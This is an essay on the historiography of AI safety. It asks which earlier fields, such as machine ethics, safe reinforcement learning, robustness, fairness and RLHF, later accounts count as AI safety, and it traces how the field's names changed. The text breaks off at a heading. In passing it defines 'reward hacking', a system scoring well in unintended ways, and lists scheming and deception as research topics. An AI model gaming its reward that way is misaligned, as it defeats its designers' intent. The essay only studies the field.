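# Which Past Research Counts as AI Safety: How Later Accounts Include and Exclude Earlier Work

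## What AI safety is and which earlier research is in dispute

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. The name is recent, but much of the work it now covers is older. People who write the field's history disagree about which of that older work to count.

Accounts of AI safety disagree about whether it includes machine ethics, which is research on building machines that make or follow moral judgements. In 2011 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave a conference paper that is often credited with coining the term "AI safety", including by UofL News (2024) in *UofL AI safety expert says artificial superintelligence could harm humanity*. Its subtitle is "Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach". In the printed version, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), he wanted engineers to build inherently safe machines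 instead of machines that debate right and wrong. But the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) puts machine ethics inside alignment research, and alignment inside AI safety. Whether machine ethics papers count as AI safety research therefore depends on which account a reader follows.

### Four terms

*What is AI Safety?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives a definition that is adequate for everyday purposes. It covers accidents (errors, brittle behaviour), misuse (fraud, cyberattacks) and loss of human control over systems that pursue goals in unsafe ways. How far the term extends beyond that is disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus in practice on what makes a research topic AI safety. The definitions they compare range from all harm reduction to only catastrophes caused by future systems.

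AI existential safety is the part of AI safety concerned with human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, defines it as preventing risks morally comparable to human extinction or worse. Some writers use "AI safety" mostly to mean this part. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, begin their sketch of AI safety with two theorists of existential risk, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, give extinction as the characteristic danger in AI safety, inequity in fairness research, and accidents in robotics.

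Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values that its designers or users intend. Burden's version lets the values belong to a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, so a system that faithfully serves a fraudster is aligned with the fraudster and unsafe for everyone else. People often treat alignment and safety as the same thing. *Safety without alignment* (2023) criticizes this confusion and treats alignment as one route to safety, and probably not the best.

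Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more able or more useful. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define safety research by its aim rather than its effect, so a project that aims at safety can also advance capabilities.

### Six disputed bodies of work

Machine ethics took shape in the 2000s, mostly among philosophers and computer scientists who asked whether a machine could apply a moral theory and which theory it should apply. Four of the papers Yampolskiy cites come from one 2006 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. The related field of roboethics concerns the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. Labels for such work multiplied quickly, and Yampolskiy lists ten, including "artificial morals", "computational ethics" and "cyborg ethics".

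In safe reinforcement learning, programs learn by trial and error to collect rewards, but they must respect safety limits while they learn or when people use them. By 1998 a machine learning conference had published a paper on keeping adaptive agents well behaved, which Yampolskiy later cited as concrete safety work already under way. This research builds on safety engineering, the much older study of how accidents happen in complex technical systems and how to prevent them. Andrus and colleagues describe a related line of work in robotics, where "safety" meant that nobody gets hurt in a crash, and researchers used mathematical verification and physical redundancy, as fields like aerospace had before them. For instance, an automated car might plan an assertive lane change, with a separate safety check that can take over if other drivers behave unexpectedly.

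Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail. In 2013 researchers found that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it with high confidence, and a large literature on attacks and defences followed. Its vocabulary comes from computer security. For example, before testing a model, researchers specify a "threat model" of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

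Explainable AI gives people reasons for a model's outputs. Interest grew in the 2010s along with deep neural networks, whose workings are hard to work out from their parameters. Andrus and colleagues connect this interest to worries about fair procedure when such a network makes a decision about someone. Typical methods highlighted the parts of an input that most influenced the output. Mechanistic interpretability, which is newer, tries to recover the computation inside the network, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini say it aims for a more complete causal account than the older methods gave.

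Fairness research deals with bias, discrimination and accountability in automated decisions. Andrus and colleagues trace it to data mining in the mid-2000s and, before that, to work on biased computer systems. They say it gained momentum from ProPublica's investigation of racial disparities in software used for pretrial detention. Technical work in the field defines and measures fairness, either for individuals (similar people get similar treatment) or for groups (groups get similar acceptance or error rates). Researchers in the field called their subject fairness, accountability and transparency, or AI ethics.

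Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. It works because people can often judge an answer to a complex request more easily than they can write a good one. The standard early reference is a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, and by 2022 OpenAI was using the method to train language models and describing this as alignment work. The dispute over the other five is whether to count them as AI safety. RLHF was counted as safety research from the start, but some later writers have reclassified it as capabilities research.

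### What makes a research field, and why its parts differ in age

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "field" for any recognisably cohesive community of researchers inquiring into a subject. To date the start of a field, it helps to consider its components separately: people who know of each other, places to publish and meet, funding, problems they agree are theirs, and a name. These seldom appear at the same time. Hackett, Parker and colleagues (2017), in *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work*, describe how fields usually form. Researchers in several places start on similar problems without knowing of each other's efforts, and publish in scattered journals. Through those publications they gradually notice their common interest and begin to talk. Their networks become close groups, and debate within them slowly produces agreement on problems, definitions and techniques.

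AI safety developed over half a century. Burden traces the problem to the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good predicted a machine that could design better machines. Good called it humanity's last necessary invention, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The first organisation in Burden's account is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to build advanced AI safely. The institute only later turned to the dangers of advanced AI as such, and Burden says it is unclear exactly when, which makes 2000 an uncertain starting date. Yampolskiy introduced his name for the field in 2011, when, as he recalled in 2024, such work had no funding, journals or conferences.

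In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, awarded $6.5 million in grants for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. In 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* provided an agreed list of five technical problems, including "reward hacking" (a system scoring well in a way its designers did not want) and "safe exploration" (trying new actions without causing harm). These events explain why Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, say that AI safety and AI ethics were substantially formalised from the mid-2010s, even though they trace both back to technology ethics, the social study of technology and safety engineering.

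Yampolskiy had urged his readers to start specialised journals and conferences. Ten years after his talk, Andrus and colleagues found regular workshops at the big machine learning conferences but no independent conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, still report that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety, so the field's start cannot be dated by its first conference. They had to assemble their collection of safety papers from an earlier dataset and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, whereas for AI ethics they could use the proceedings of two conferences.

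Fairness research developed in a different order, with a workshop and then its own conference, now called FAccT, within a few years of gaining momentum. Here too the dates differ slightly, with Andrus and colleagues placing the conference's founding in 2017 and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh placing it in 2018.

Researchers in the field are mostly recent arrivals. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 self-identified AI safety and ethics researchers and found that they had an average of 4.4 years' experience. The figure is rough because the sample came largely from one conference, but it suggests that many current researchers know the field's earlier decades only through other people's accounts.

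### What hangs on the boundary

A field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and which research they take seriously. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that, outside universities, these boundaries also affect who is regarded as an expert and included in public and political discussions. The effect on who is included may be large in AI safety. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes how the community formed through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises that work as showing that a relatively small group has outsized influence over policy.

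Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics also mostly write papers with others in their own field, with Roytburg and Miller finding that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Individuals were less clearly divided, since about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score 3,555 papers and classed 95.4% as disengaged from the other field's concerns. They describe the two fields as competing for scarce attention, preparedness and funding.

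Company policy also gives the boundary practical effect. AI developers publish frameworks listing the dangers that oblige them to act. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, finds that these frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and loss of control. Most do not require action on discriminatory harm, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do. Silva argues that the frameworks determine which tests people build, and that these tests influence which research can get funded and published. The first claim is easier to believe than the second, for which Silva offers little direct evidence.

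The size of the field, and therefore whether it looks neglected to a funder, depends on which research counts as safety. Silva classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, excluding generic robustness and explainability from safety, and counted 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% over that period. Roytburg and Miller included robustness and explainability and found nearly equal numbers for the same years, with 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. The two studies cover somewhat different conferences, so their totals are not exactly comparable, but Silva attributes the narrower safety class to scope and calls that scope "a definitional choice". If the count is restricted further to controlling untrusted systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities,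 and biological risk, 28 of Silva's safety papers remain.

People also give credit long after the work is done. In December 2024 the Future of Life Institute, in *Future Of Life Award 2024* (2024), honoured three scholars for "laying the foundations of modern computer ethics and AI safety": Batya Friedman, who founded a method for designing technology around human values; Steve Omohundro, who studied the drives that goal-seeking AI systems would tend to develop; and, posthumously, the philosopher James Moor. The institute based its citation for Moor on his article "What Is Computer Ethics?". Moor also wrote one of the 2006 papers on machine ethics, and Yampolskiy cites it when he says that nobody needs machines that are "Full Ethical Agents".

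## When an earlier work belongs to a later field

The Future of Life Institute's award implies that James Moor belongs to AI safety. Whether he does depends on what makes an old work part of a newer field, and people who write a field's history seldom say what rule they follow. Hinkle (1982), in *Reconstructing the History of Sociological Theory*, complained that introductions to histories of sociological theory had skipped this question since 1915. There are at least six possible rules, and a writer can switch between them without noticing.

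### Six tests

The most natural test of whether a paper counts as AI safety is whether its authors said they were trying to prevent harm from AI systems. Using this test respects what people thought they were doing, but it leaves out work that helped with safety by accident, such as a study of odd errors in image recognition by someone who was only curious about neural networks. It also relies on authors to be candid, and in a paper's introduction they may state whichever aim their readers are likely to reward.

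The name that researchers gave their own field at the time is easier to check, because anyone can search for it. For AI safety, this criterion excludes almost everything before 2011 and includes any later paper that borrowed the name. Words also change meaning; early roboticists, for instance, used "safety" for a narrower subject.

Sameness of the problem avoids the difficulty with names, because an old paper counts if it worked on the later field's question, even if it used a different name for it. But the answer depends on how generally the question is stated. Engineers who worked on exploding boilers count if the question is how to stop a powerful machine from doing harm, but very few people before the 1990s count if it is how to stop a learning program from gaming its reward. I think this makes sameness of the problem the easiest of the six criteria to manipulate.

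A shared method is weak evidence that an earlier work belongs to a later field, because many fields use the same methods. Safety researchers and advertisers, for example, use much of the same statistics. If method decided what counts as AI safety, the field would include the mathematicians who verified aircraft controls, provided later researchers use the same proofs on AI systems, but exclude philosophers who asked the field's question and answered it with thought experiments.

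Under a test based on citation or training, earlier work counts if later researchers learned from it through an unbroken chain of references or teachers. Work that nobody in the later field read is excluded, however similar it was. But a citation may be hostile, as Yampolskiy's citation of Moor was, and work can be influential without being cited. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote of "obliteration by incorporation", in which, as *This Week's Citation Classic* explains, an idea's source disappears once the idea becomes part of accepted knowledge.

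The final test is later effect, by which a work counts if it helped the later field do what it does, whatever its authors intended. This test can include a great deal, even faster computer chips. It can also exclude work that passes every other test, and some writers use it to reclassify RLHF from safety to capabilities research. Because effects keep accumulating, a paper's status can change decades after publication.

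### Who discovered the reflex?

These tests give different answers in the history of the reflex, an involuntary movement such as a blink. In *A Vital Rationalist*, an English selection of his writings on the history of science, the French philosopher Canguilhem recounts an 1858 dispute over who first had the idea. Until then, the leading candidates were Marshall Hall and Johannes Müller, with Hall two months earlier. A. L. Jeitteles, a professor of medicine at Olmütz, argued that the true founder was George Prochaska of Prague, whose 1784 work already contained the whole theory. Emil du Bois-Reymond, Müller's successor in Berlin, replied that Descartes had described reflex movement correctly about a century and a half before Prochaska.

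On the label, Prochaska has the better claim. He wrote page after page about the "reflection" of sensory impressions into motor ones, while Descartes used the expression "reflected spirits" once, for behaviour that Canguilhem says was not strictly a reflex. If it is enough to have described the phenomenon, Descartes wins, because he had described the blink of an eyelid. (Canguilhem objects that describing a reflex is not the same as defining one.)

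Neither Descartes nor Prochaska has a strong claim based on citation. Müller may not have known about Descartes, and he and Hall may not have read Prochaska directly. Prochaska's claim based on later influence is also weak, since even Jeitteles had to explain why people had ignored Prochaska for so long. Jeitteles's explanation, which Canguilhem finds sensible, was that Albrecht von Haller, the great authority of the time, had drawn attention away from the spinal cord by teaching that muscles contain a force of their own. A historian could accept all of these facts and still credit Descartes, Prochaska, or Hall and Müller.

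### The warnings against precursors

Canguilhem thought it was a mistake to search for precursors. A precursor is supposed to have gone some way along a path that somebody else finished. For Canguilhem, two people were on the same path only if they asked the same questions for the same reasons, with the same guiding concepts, defined by the same systems of thought. Aristarchus of Samos proposed in antiquity that the earth goes round the sun, and Copernicus invoked his authority. Canguilhem still denied that this made Aristarchus a precursor, because Copernicus was building a complete rational system of astronomy and criticised all earlier theories for not being one.

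Canguilhem says the same of Pierre Louis Maupertuis, an eighteenth-century writer. Most historians of biology, he says, treat Maupertuis as a forerunner of genetics. Maupertuis used probability to judge whether an abnormality ran in a family by chance, and he explained hybrids by hereditary atoms that combined during mating. Gregor Mendel also counted and calculated, but he worked on a problem he had invented himself. He treated heredity as a set of independent characters and used hybrids to separate them and measure how often each appeared in later generations. Maupertuis meets a loose version of the method test, but he did not work on Mendel's problem.

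Merton's complaint was about vague resemblance. In a 1967 essay, he separated true rediscoveries, in which the earlier and later ideas are equivalent, from anticipations, which overlap with the later idea but miss some of its implications, and adumbrations, which only dimly foreshadow it. He called the dedicated search for adumbrations "adumbrationism". He accepted that discoveries repeat, having studied such repetitions in an earlier paper, which said that the point was not to ask who said it first (Merton, 1963). Searching for adumbrations is a poor guide to history because the search nearly always succeeds. The economic historian Rosenberg opens an essay on the computing pioneer Charles Babbage with a similar point, borrowing the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's remark that everything important has been said before by someone who did not discover it.

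Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, was concerned with what authors could have meant. He used the term "mythology of prolepsis" for confusing an episode's significance for us with its meaning for the person involved. His example was the claim that the Renaissance began when Petrarch climbed Mont Ventoux. The claim may be fair in hindsight, but it cannot describe anything Petrarch was trying to do.

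Skinner (1969) also warned in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* that a chance similarity of terms can lead historians to "discover" a view in someone who could not have meant to contribute to the subject. For example, scholars had credited the medieval writer Marsilius of Padua with the later doctrine of the separation of powers. Skinner said in an interview, *Quentin Skinner*, that such mistakes rest on the assumption that certain concepts recur throughout history with a fixed meaning.

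In the case of AI safety, the warnings apply more strongly to claims of priority, such as "he had the idea of alignment in 1960", than to claims of membership. Canguilhem's standard would divide almost any active field, since close colleagues often ask different questions for different reasons. Two papers can both belong to AI safety without one completing the other. Skinner's warning is also compatible with the later-effect test, provided that the historian says "this turned out to matter for AI safety" and not "this was an attempt at AI safety".

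Skinner and Canguilhem each supply part of a good reply to the more severe versions of the warning. Skinner concedes that nobody can read a classic writer without some expectations about what the writer must have been saying. Canguilhem goes further and says that the historian of mathematics has to take a provisional definition of mathematics from living mathematicians, because there was no definition before there was mathematics. He also allows historians to construct subjects that no past science recognised, such as the use of probability in nineteenth-century biology and social science. That subject includes data on the height of army recruits and tests of schoolchildren.

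So a present-day category can be harmless if the writer declares it. If a writer says "I count all research on preventing harm from AI, whatever its authors called it", readers can leave out the machine ethicists and count again. But the declaration is easily lost when other people repeat the total or the founding date. Even with the declaration, a claim about what the earlier authors believed needs evidence from their own time.

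### Boundary-work

Choosing a test also has consequences for the people who choose it. Philosophers had long tried to say what separates science from everything else. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn asked instead how scientists draw that line in practice and what they gain from it. He described how scientists credit science with selected characteristics in order to mark off some other activity as non-science. He called this boundary-work and found that it serves three purposes.

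One purpose of drawing a field's boundaries is to expand into territory that another profession claims. John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, wanted more authority and public money for science. He described science as empirical and useful when he contrasted it with the work of the clergy, but as theoretical and valuable for its own sake when he contrasted it with the work of engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs seemed to have been developed without science.

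Another purpose is to keep authority and resources for one group by turning rivals into outsiders. Gieryn called this monopolization, and later writing usually calls it expulsion. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists argued that phrenology, which read a person's character from the bumps on the skull, was not a science. George Combe, its leading local advocate, failed to get a university chair and could not form a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Yet physiological psychology took over some of phrenology's ideas. A field can absorb a body of work and still refuse to admit the people who did it. A history of AI safety that uses an idea from a neighbouring field but leaves out the people who developed it may be doing the same.

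The remaining purpose is to protect autonomy, often by placing blame elsewhere. In 1982 some American officials feared that open research was helping the Soviet military. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences answered that university research was basic science, and that the leaks came from equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. The panel also told legislators that basic science was essential to technological progress, including progress in military technology.

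Gieryn thought the same style was useful for drawing lines between specialties inside science, so it is reasonable to look for it in AI safety. Applying the idea to a field's past stretches it a little, because his scientists were mostly fighting over people and money of their own day, while a historian who leaves out a paper from 1998 takes nothing directly from its author. Leaving it out matters for who gets credit, funding and attention now.

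### Motives and the evidence for them

Gieryn's purposes and the quarrel over the reflex suggest several motives for counting earlier work or leaving it out. One of them, focus, is not in Gieryn's scheme, and it may be closer to a reason for the decision than to an interest served by it. For each motive, there is also an innocent one that would lead to the same decision.

| Motive | What the writer stands to gain | Another reason for the same decision |
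|---|---|---|
| Include: respectability | A young field acquires an established academic past | The older work did study the same problem |
| Include: numbers | The field looks large and active | The writer uses a broad definition throughout |
| Include: allies | Neighbouring researchers have a reason to cooperate | The two groups already rely on each other's results |
| Include: priority | The writer's own school or country gets credit for being first | The early work did come first |
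| Exclude: focus | Attention stays on the danger the writer thinks is worst | A narrower subject is easier to survey or teach |
| Exclude: funding | Fewer groups compete for the same money | The excluded work had a different aim |
| Exclude: blame | Harm from the excluded work becomes somebody else's responsibility | Its effects were mostly outside safety |
| Exclude: distance from a rival | The writer's side looks more serious or more scientific | The methods have little in common |

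Someone raising money can use a broad count to make a field look important or a narrow count to make it look neglected, so it is far too easy to find a motive for either. Silva gave scope as the reason for the narrower count of safety papers, and the possibility that Silva gained from it is not evidence of a hidden motive.

What people said at the time is better evidence. Jeitteles expressed his national pride openly when he called Prochaska "our eminent, and today insufficiently honored, compatriot" and asked for the gratitude of the Czech fatherland. For AI safety, the equivalent would be a grant application, email or forum post in which someone says that a broader definition would bring in allies, or that a narrower one would keep out a rival.

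Applying a test unevenly also shows that something else influenced the judgment, though not what. Du Bois-Reymond dismissed Prochaska as someone who did not know what he was doing when he wrote about reflection. Yet he credited Descartes with anticipating both the word "reflex" and the idea, although Descartes had used the related phrase only once. Canguilhem points out that the same standard would count against Descartes too. He suggests that du Bois-Reymond was motivated by loyalty to Müller, contempt for a Czech professor, and a wish to give mechanistic biology a famous ancestor. At one point Canguilhem writes only that du Bois-Reymond "may" have been aiming at a rival school of biologists, but later he states outright that the affair was a conflict between mechanism and vitalism. Du Bois-Reymond was speaking in Müller's memory, which supports loyalty as a motive. The other motives seem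 plausible to me but less certain.

A boundary that people move when their goal changes is stronger evidence of a self-interested motive than one that is merely convenient for them. The Academy's panel separated basic from applied science when it argued against government controls, and blurred the distinction when it argued for support. Similarly, if an organisation counted fairness research as AI safety in its recruiting material but left it out when dividing up grants, that would be stronger evidence than any amount of reasoning about its interests. It would help to know whether organisations without those interests drew the same lines. An honest search must also look for cases in which people draw a boundary that loses them money or credit, which should count against the motive.

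Even good evidence of a motive does not show dishonesty. Gieryn says that nobody can accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the panel of "bad faith", because science really is both pure and applied, theoretical and empirical. Their interests guided which true description they chose. The same could hold for someone who counts a paper on robot crashes as AI safety in one setting and as engineering in another. A self-interested boundary may also be the right one. The anatomists had careers to protect, but they were right to reject phrenology.

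## Competing definitions of AI safety and changes of name

A definition is the most transparent way to set a field's boundary, because anyone can check a paper against it. AI safety has several definitions, and people who worry about dangerous AI have also renamed their subject every few years. The different definitions and the name changes both affect which older work seems to belong to the field.

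### Three conceptions

Harding and Kirk-Giannini sort definitions of AI safety into three conceptions. On the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. The size of the harm doesn't matter, so research on biased hiring software counts as much as research on AI-assisted bioterrorism. On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause. On the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, and a project qualifies by using that field's methods, which are to identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend ways to reduce the total risk.

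The Engineering Conception has to define AI safety by its methods, because if it required only that AI safety share safety engineering's goal, it would be the same as the Safety Conception. Applied strictly, it excludes arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power, philosophical work on which values an AI should have, and proposals to license large models. Many people who borrow from engineering do not define the field this narrowly. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), parts of software safety engineering apply to AI but are not enough, because people write the control structure of ordinary software explicitly, while an AI system learns its own.

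Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that AI safety researchers often profess the Safety Conception but work with a narrower one. They use the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are applying, and its operative concept, which actually determines how they use the word. They cite broad definitions from the US AI Safety Institute and other bodies as evidence of the manifest concept. Their evidence of the operative concept is the Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers that gives the danger misaligned AI poses to civilisation as its reason for existing, and a 2024 paper that describes "The AI Safety Problem" as a threat to human survival. Wikipedia's article combines the broad and narrow views, defining the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harm but adding that it is particularly concerned with existential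 risk.

Most of this evidence concerns what people write about the field. It is stronger evidence that different people profess different definitions than that anyone professes one definition and acts on another. A podcast interview from the Future of Life Institute, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), provides better evidence of the second. Critch, a Berkeley researcher who works on extinction risk from AI, had heard many people say that "self driving car navigation is not really AI safety". Anyone who says this is applying a narrow concept to a case that the broad definition plainly covers. The company frameworks that Silva studied also suggest that people use a narrow concept in practice, since most require action on catastrophic dangers but not on discrimination.

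A paper's definition of AI safety can also be narrower than the examples it uses. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines AI safety by the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. But its examples include a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase, and it describes avoiding such damage as a realistic goal for the technology of the time. A writer's stated definition is therefore a poor guide to which works they will include.

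### The argument for the broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend the Safety Conception. They are doing what philosophers call conceptual engineering, which means asking what a term should mean. They want a concept of AI safety to explain why the recognised research programmes belong to one field and to help reduce harm from AI.

They argue that the broad definition is useful for explanation because it connects work that otherwise has little in common, such as philosophical arguments about power-seeking and technical methods for spotting unusual inputs. The Catastrophic Conception does worse because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. Putting these two problems in different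 fields hides their common cause.

One argument about how to define AI safety compares how well three imaginary research communities would reduce harm. One ranks projects only by how much harm they should prevent. The other two exclude some projects, either because the harm is not catastrophic or because the method is not engineering. According to this argument, these restrictions exclude useful projects and experts. A narrow definition can also make a paper's status as safety research depend on how it is presented. Two papers might report similar experiments on current models, but only the one that adds a claim about future systems would count.

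The comparison between communities is weaker than it looks, because the first community ranks projects well by stipulation. A real community with a broad definition could rank them badly or spread its attention too thinly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the related worry that their proposal would neglect catastrophes. They say the broad community will put work on catastrophes first if that work does the most good, but this is true only if its members can tell which work does the most good. The point about common causes is stronger because it does not depend on how well anyone sets priorities.

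Even the Safety Conception excludes a good deal of work on the ethics of AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that it leaves out questions about power and legitimacy, which are not naturally questions about harm. It also leaves out work that values transparency for its own sake. Algorithmic recourse, for instance, explains to people why an automated decision went against them and may give them a way to challenge it, but does not necessarily aim to prevent future bad decisions. Proposals for accountability mainly seek justice for people whom AI has already harmed. Research on how AI could help people flourish, for example through new forms of political representation, is outside the definition too. Someone who adopts this definition therefore cannot count every paper from a fairness conference as AI safety research.

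### Applying the definition to the past

Both purposes concern the present. In practice, they imply that AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams, that funders should support work with no stated link to catastrophe, and that the two kinds of research should appear in the same venues. This advice does not depend on what happened in 1994. Reclassifying a thirty-year-old paper can prevent harm only if it leads someone to read the paper and learn from it.

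A definition with an explanatory purpose is not much more useful to a historian. It describes what unites the research programmes that people now regard as central. A historian who starts from those programmes will find precursors of whatever was central in 2025, and may overlook research that mattered at the time but that later researchers did not build on.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also use two criteria that can conflict when applied to older work. They say that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to reduce harm from AI, but that a field is a cohesive community of researchers. A researcher in 1994 could have had that aim without having such a community to join. Under their definition, we can say that this researcher worked on preventing harm from AI, but not that they were part of a field called AI safety.

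The distinction between manifest and operative concepts may be more useful for history than the definition. Historians can use it to ask what the members of any past group said their subject was, and which papers they read, funded and published.

### Starting from safety science

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how the meaning of "safety" has expanded, but does not recommend a definition. It uses the idea of "concept creep", the name psychologist Nick Haslam gave in 2016 to the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. A concept creeps horizontally when it extends to new kinds of things and vertically when it extends to milder cases. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against less powerful children. The term spread horizontally to adults in workplaces and to behaviour online, and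 vertically to acts that were unintentional or happened only once.

Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, which defines a safe system as one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They chose this definition partly because international engineering standards rely on a similar idea. Harm to health traditionally meant death, injury and severe psychological damage. Compared with this definition, AI safety has crept horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk. A discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, for instance, listed bias and disruption to labour markets among the harms to assess. AI safety has also crept vertically to include emotional wellbeing, and some researchers now propose mental-health tests for chatbots.

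They attribute much of this to the technology, since older systems were too simple and isolated to cause such harms. They do not say whether the expansion is good overall. A broader concept encourages fuller risk assessments and makes developers specify which harms they mean, but it also contributes to disputes between factions.

Their case is stronger for injustice than for extinction. Death is a standard example of harm to health, so a risk of killing everyone is arguably not a new kind of harm, although its scale and speculative cause are new. Fearnley and Habli point out that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and autonomy, which goes beyond the traditional list of harms.

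Fearnley and Habli's order of events also depends on following the word "safety" through the history of safety engineering, where existential risk is a recent concern. Harding and Kirk-Giannini follow the phrase "AI safety" instead, and say that the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase. Both accounts can be right because they trace different terms. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that their comparison includes the move from safety in general to AI safety in particular.

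The evidence for "creep", in which a single concept grew, also fits an account in which separate communities came to share a word. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) is closer to the second account. It says that AI safety, fair machine learning and research on robots that work with people "lack a common origin". It also warns against taking the names too seriously, since all three communities agree that AI should be safe, fair and able to work without constant supervision.

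### From "friendly AI" to "alignment"

People who worried about superintelligent AI did not at first call their subject AI safety. *Timeline of AI safety* says the early mission of the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was to create "friendly AI". The word "friendly" suited a machine with goals of its own, but an engineer would probably not use it for a collision-avoidance system.

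MIRI replaced the name "Friendly AI" in 2014. In the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined?*, a MIRI member recalled that the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had suggested "alignment". MIRI chose "AI alignment" over "value alignment" because it did not want people to think the whole subject was teaching values to a machine. Its draft research agenda still said "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but said "aligned AI" by 20 November.

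The new name took several years to spread. A comment in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?* traces it from a November 2014 essay by Russell to Yudkowsky in 2015 and Paul Christiano in 2016. Christiano still preferred "AI control" for part of the problem. The new name became popular in 2018, when a newsletter and the Alignment Forum adopted it.

"Alignment" then acquired a broader meaning. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, one of two blog posts on the field's vocabulary that David Krueger published between late November 2025 and early April 2026, describes the change. Krueger is a machine learning professor who founded a nonprofit opposed to the race to build superintelligence. In his account, "alignment" originally meant the hard technical problem of making an AI that people could safely trust to act for them. The later language model GPT-3 could do many tasks but did not reliably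 follow instructions, so researchers who had dismissed the problem now faced a practical version of it. They began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what people want. Krueger objects that a model can also fail because it lacks the ability to do a task, which has nothing to do with its goals.

In the companion post, Krueger's *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a researcher says, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. A historian who searches for either word will find different kinds of work at the start of those five years than at the end.

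### Krueger's account of "AI safety"

Krueger also explains how "AI safety" got its broad meaning. People concerned about existential risk adopted the term around 2015. Krueger views this as an attempt to make their subject respectable by including problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. The attempt partly succeeded. When Krueger became a research director at the UK's AI safety institute, since renamed, the other research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher. Krueger says people had popularised "AI existential safety" to counter this dilution.

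The later part of the story fits what Krueger and Critch wrote at the time. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) separated existential safety from safety in general and focused on human extinction. They listed five earlier agendas for AI safety but knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. Within months, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) adopted their distinction. The argument over names continued. A commenter on the forum post *Don't call it AI alignment* was still looking for a better term and meanwhile accepted "AGI existential safety" as relatively unambiguous.

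Critch gave a similar account in the Future of Life Institute interview, several years before Krueger's posts. Critch said that talking about safety became normal in 2015 and 2016, and that people who cared about extinction used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. Critch was not sure this had been a mistake, because computer scientists had found it hard to discuss bad outcomes at all, but thought it was causing real confusion by 2020. Two months after the interview, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch acknowledged that a broad phrase might seem useful for building coalitions.

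So Krueger did not invent the explanation in hindsight. But Critch and Krueger wrote ARCHES together, so their accounts are not independent, and both wanted people to use the narrower term. Their accounts also differ slightly, since Krueger says people broadened what "AI safety" covered, whereas Critch says they kept the narrow meaning and used a broader word for it. Both may have happened, with the broad meaning in published papers and the narrow one in conversation.

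### The documents of 2015 and 2016

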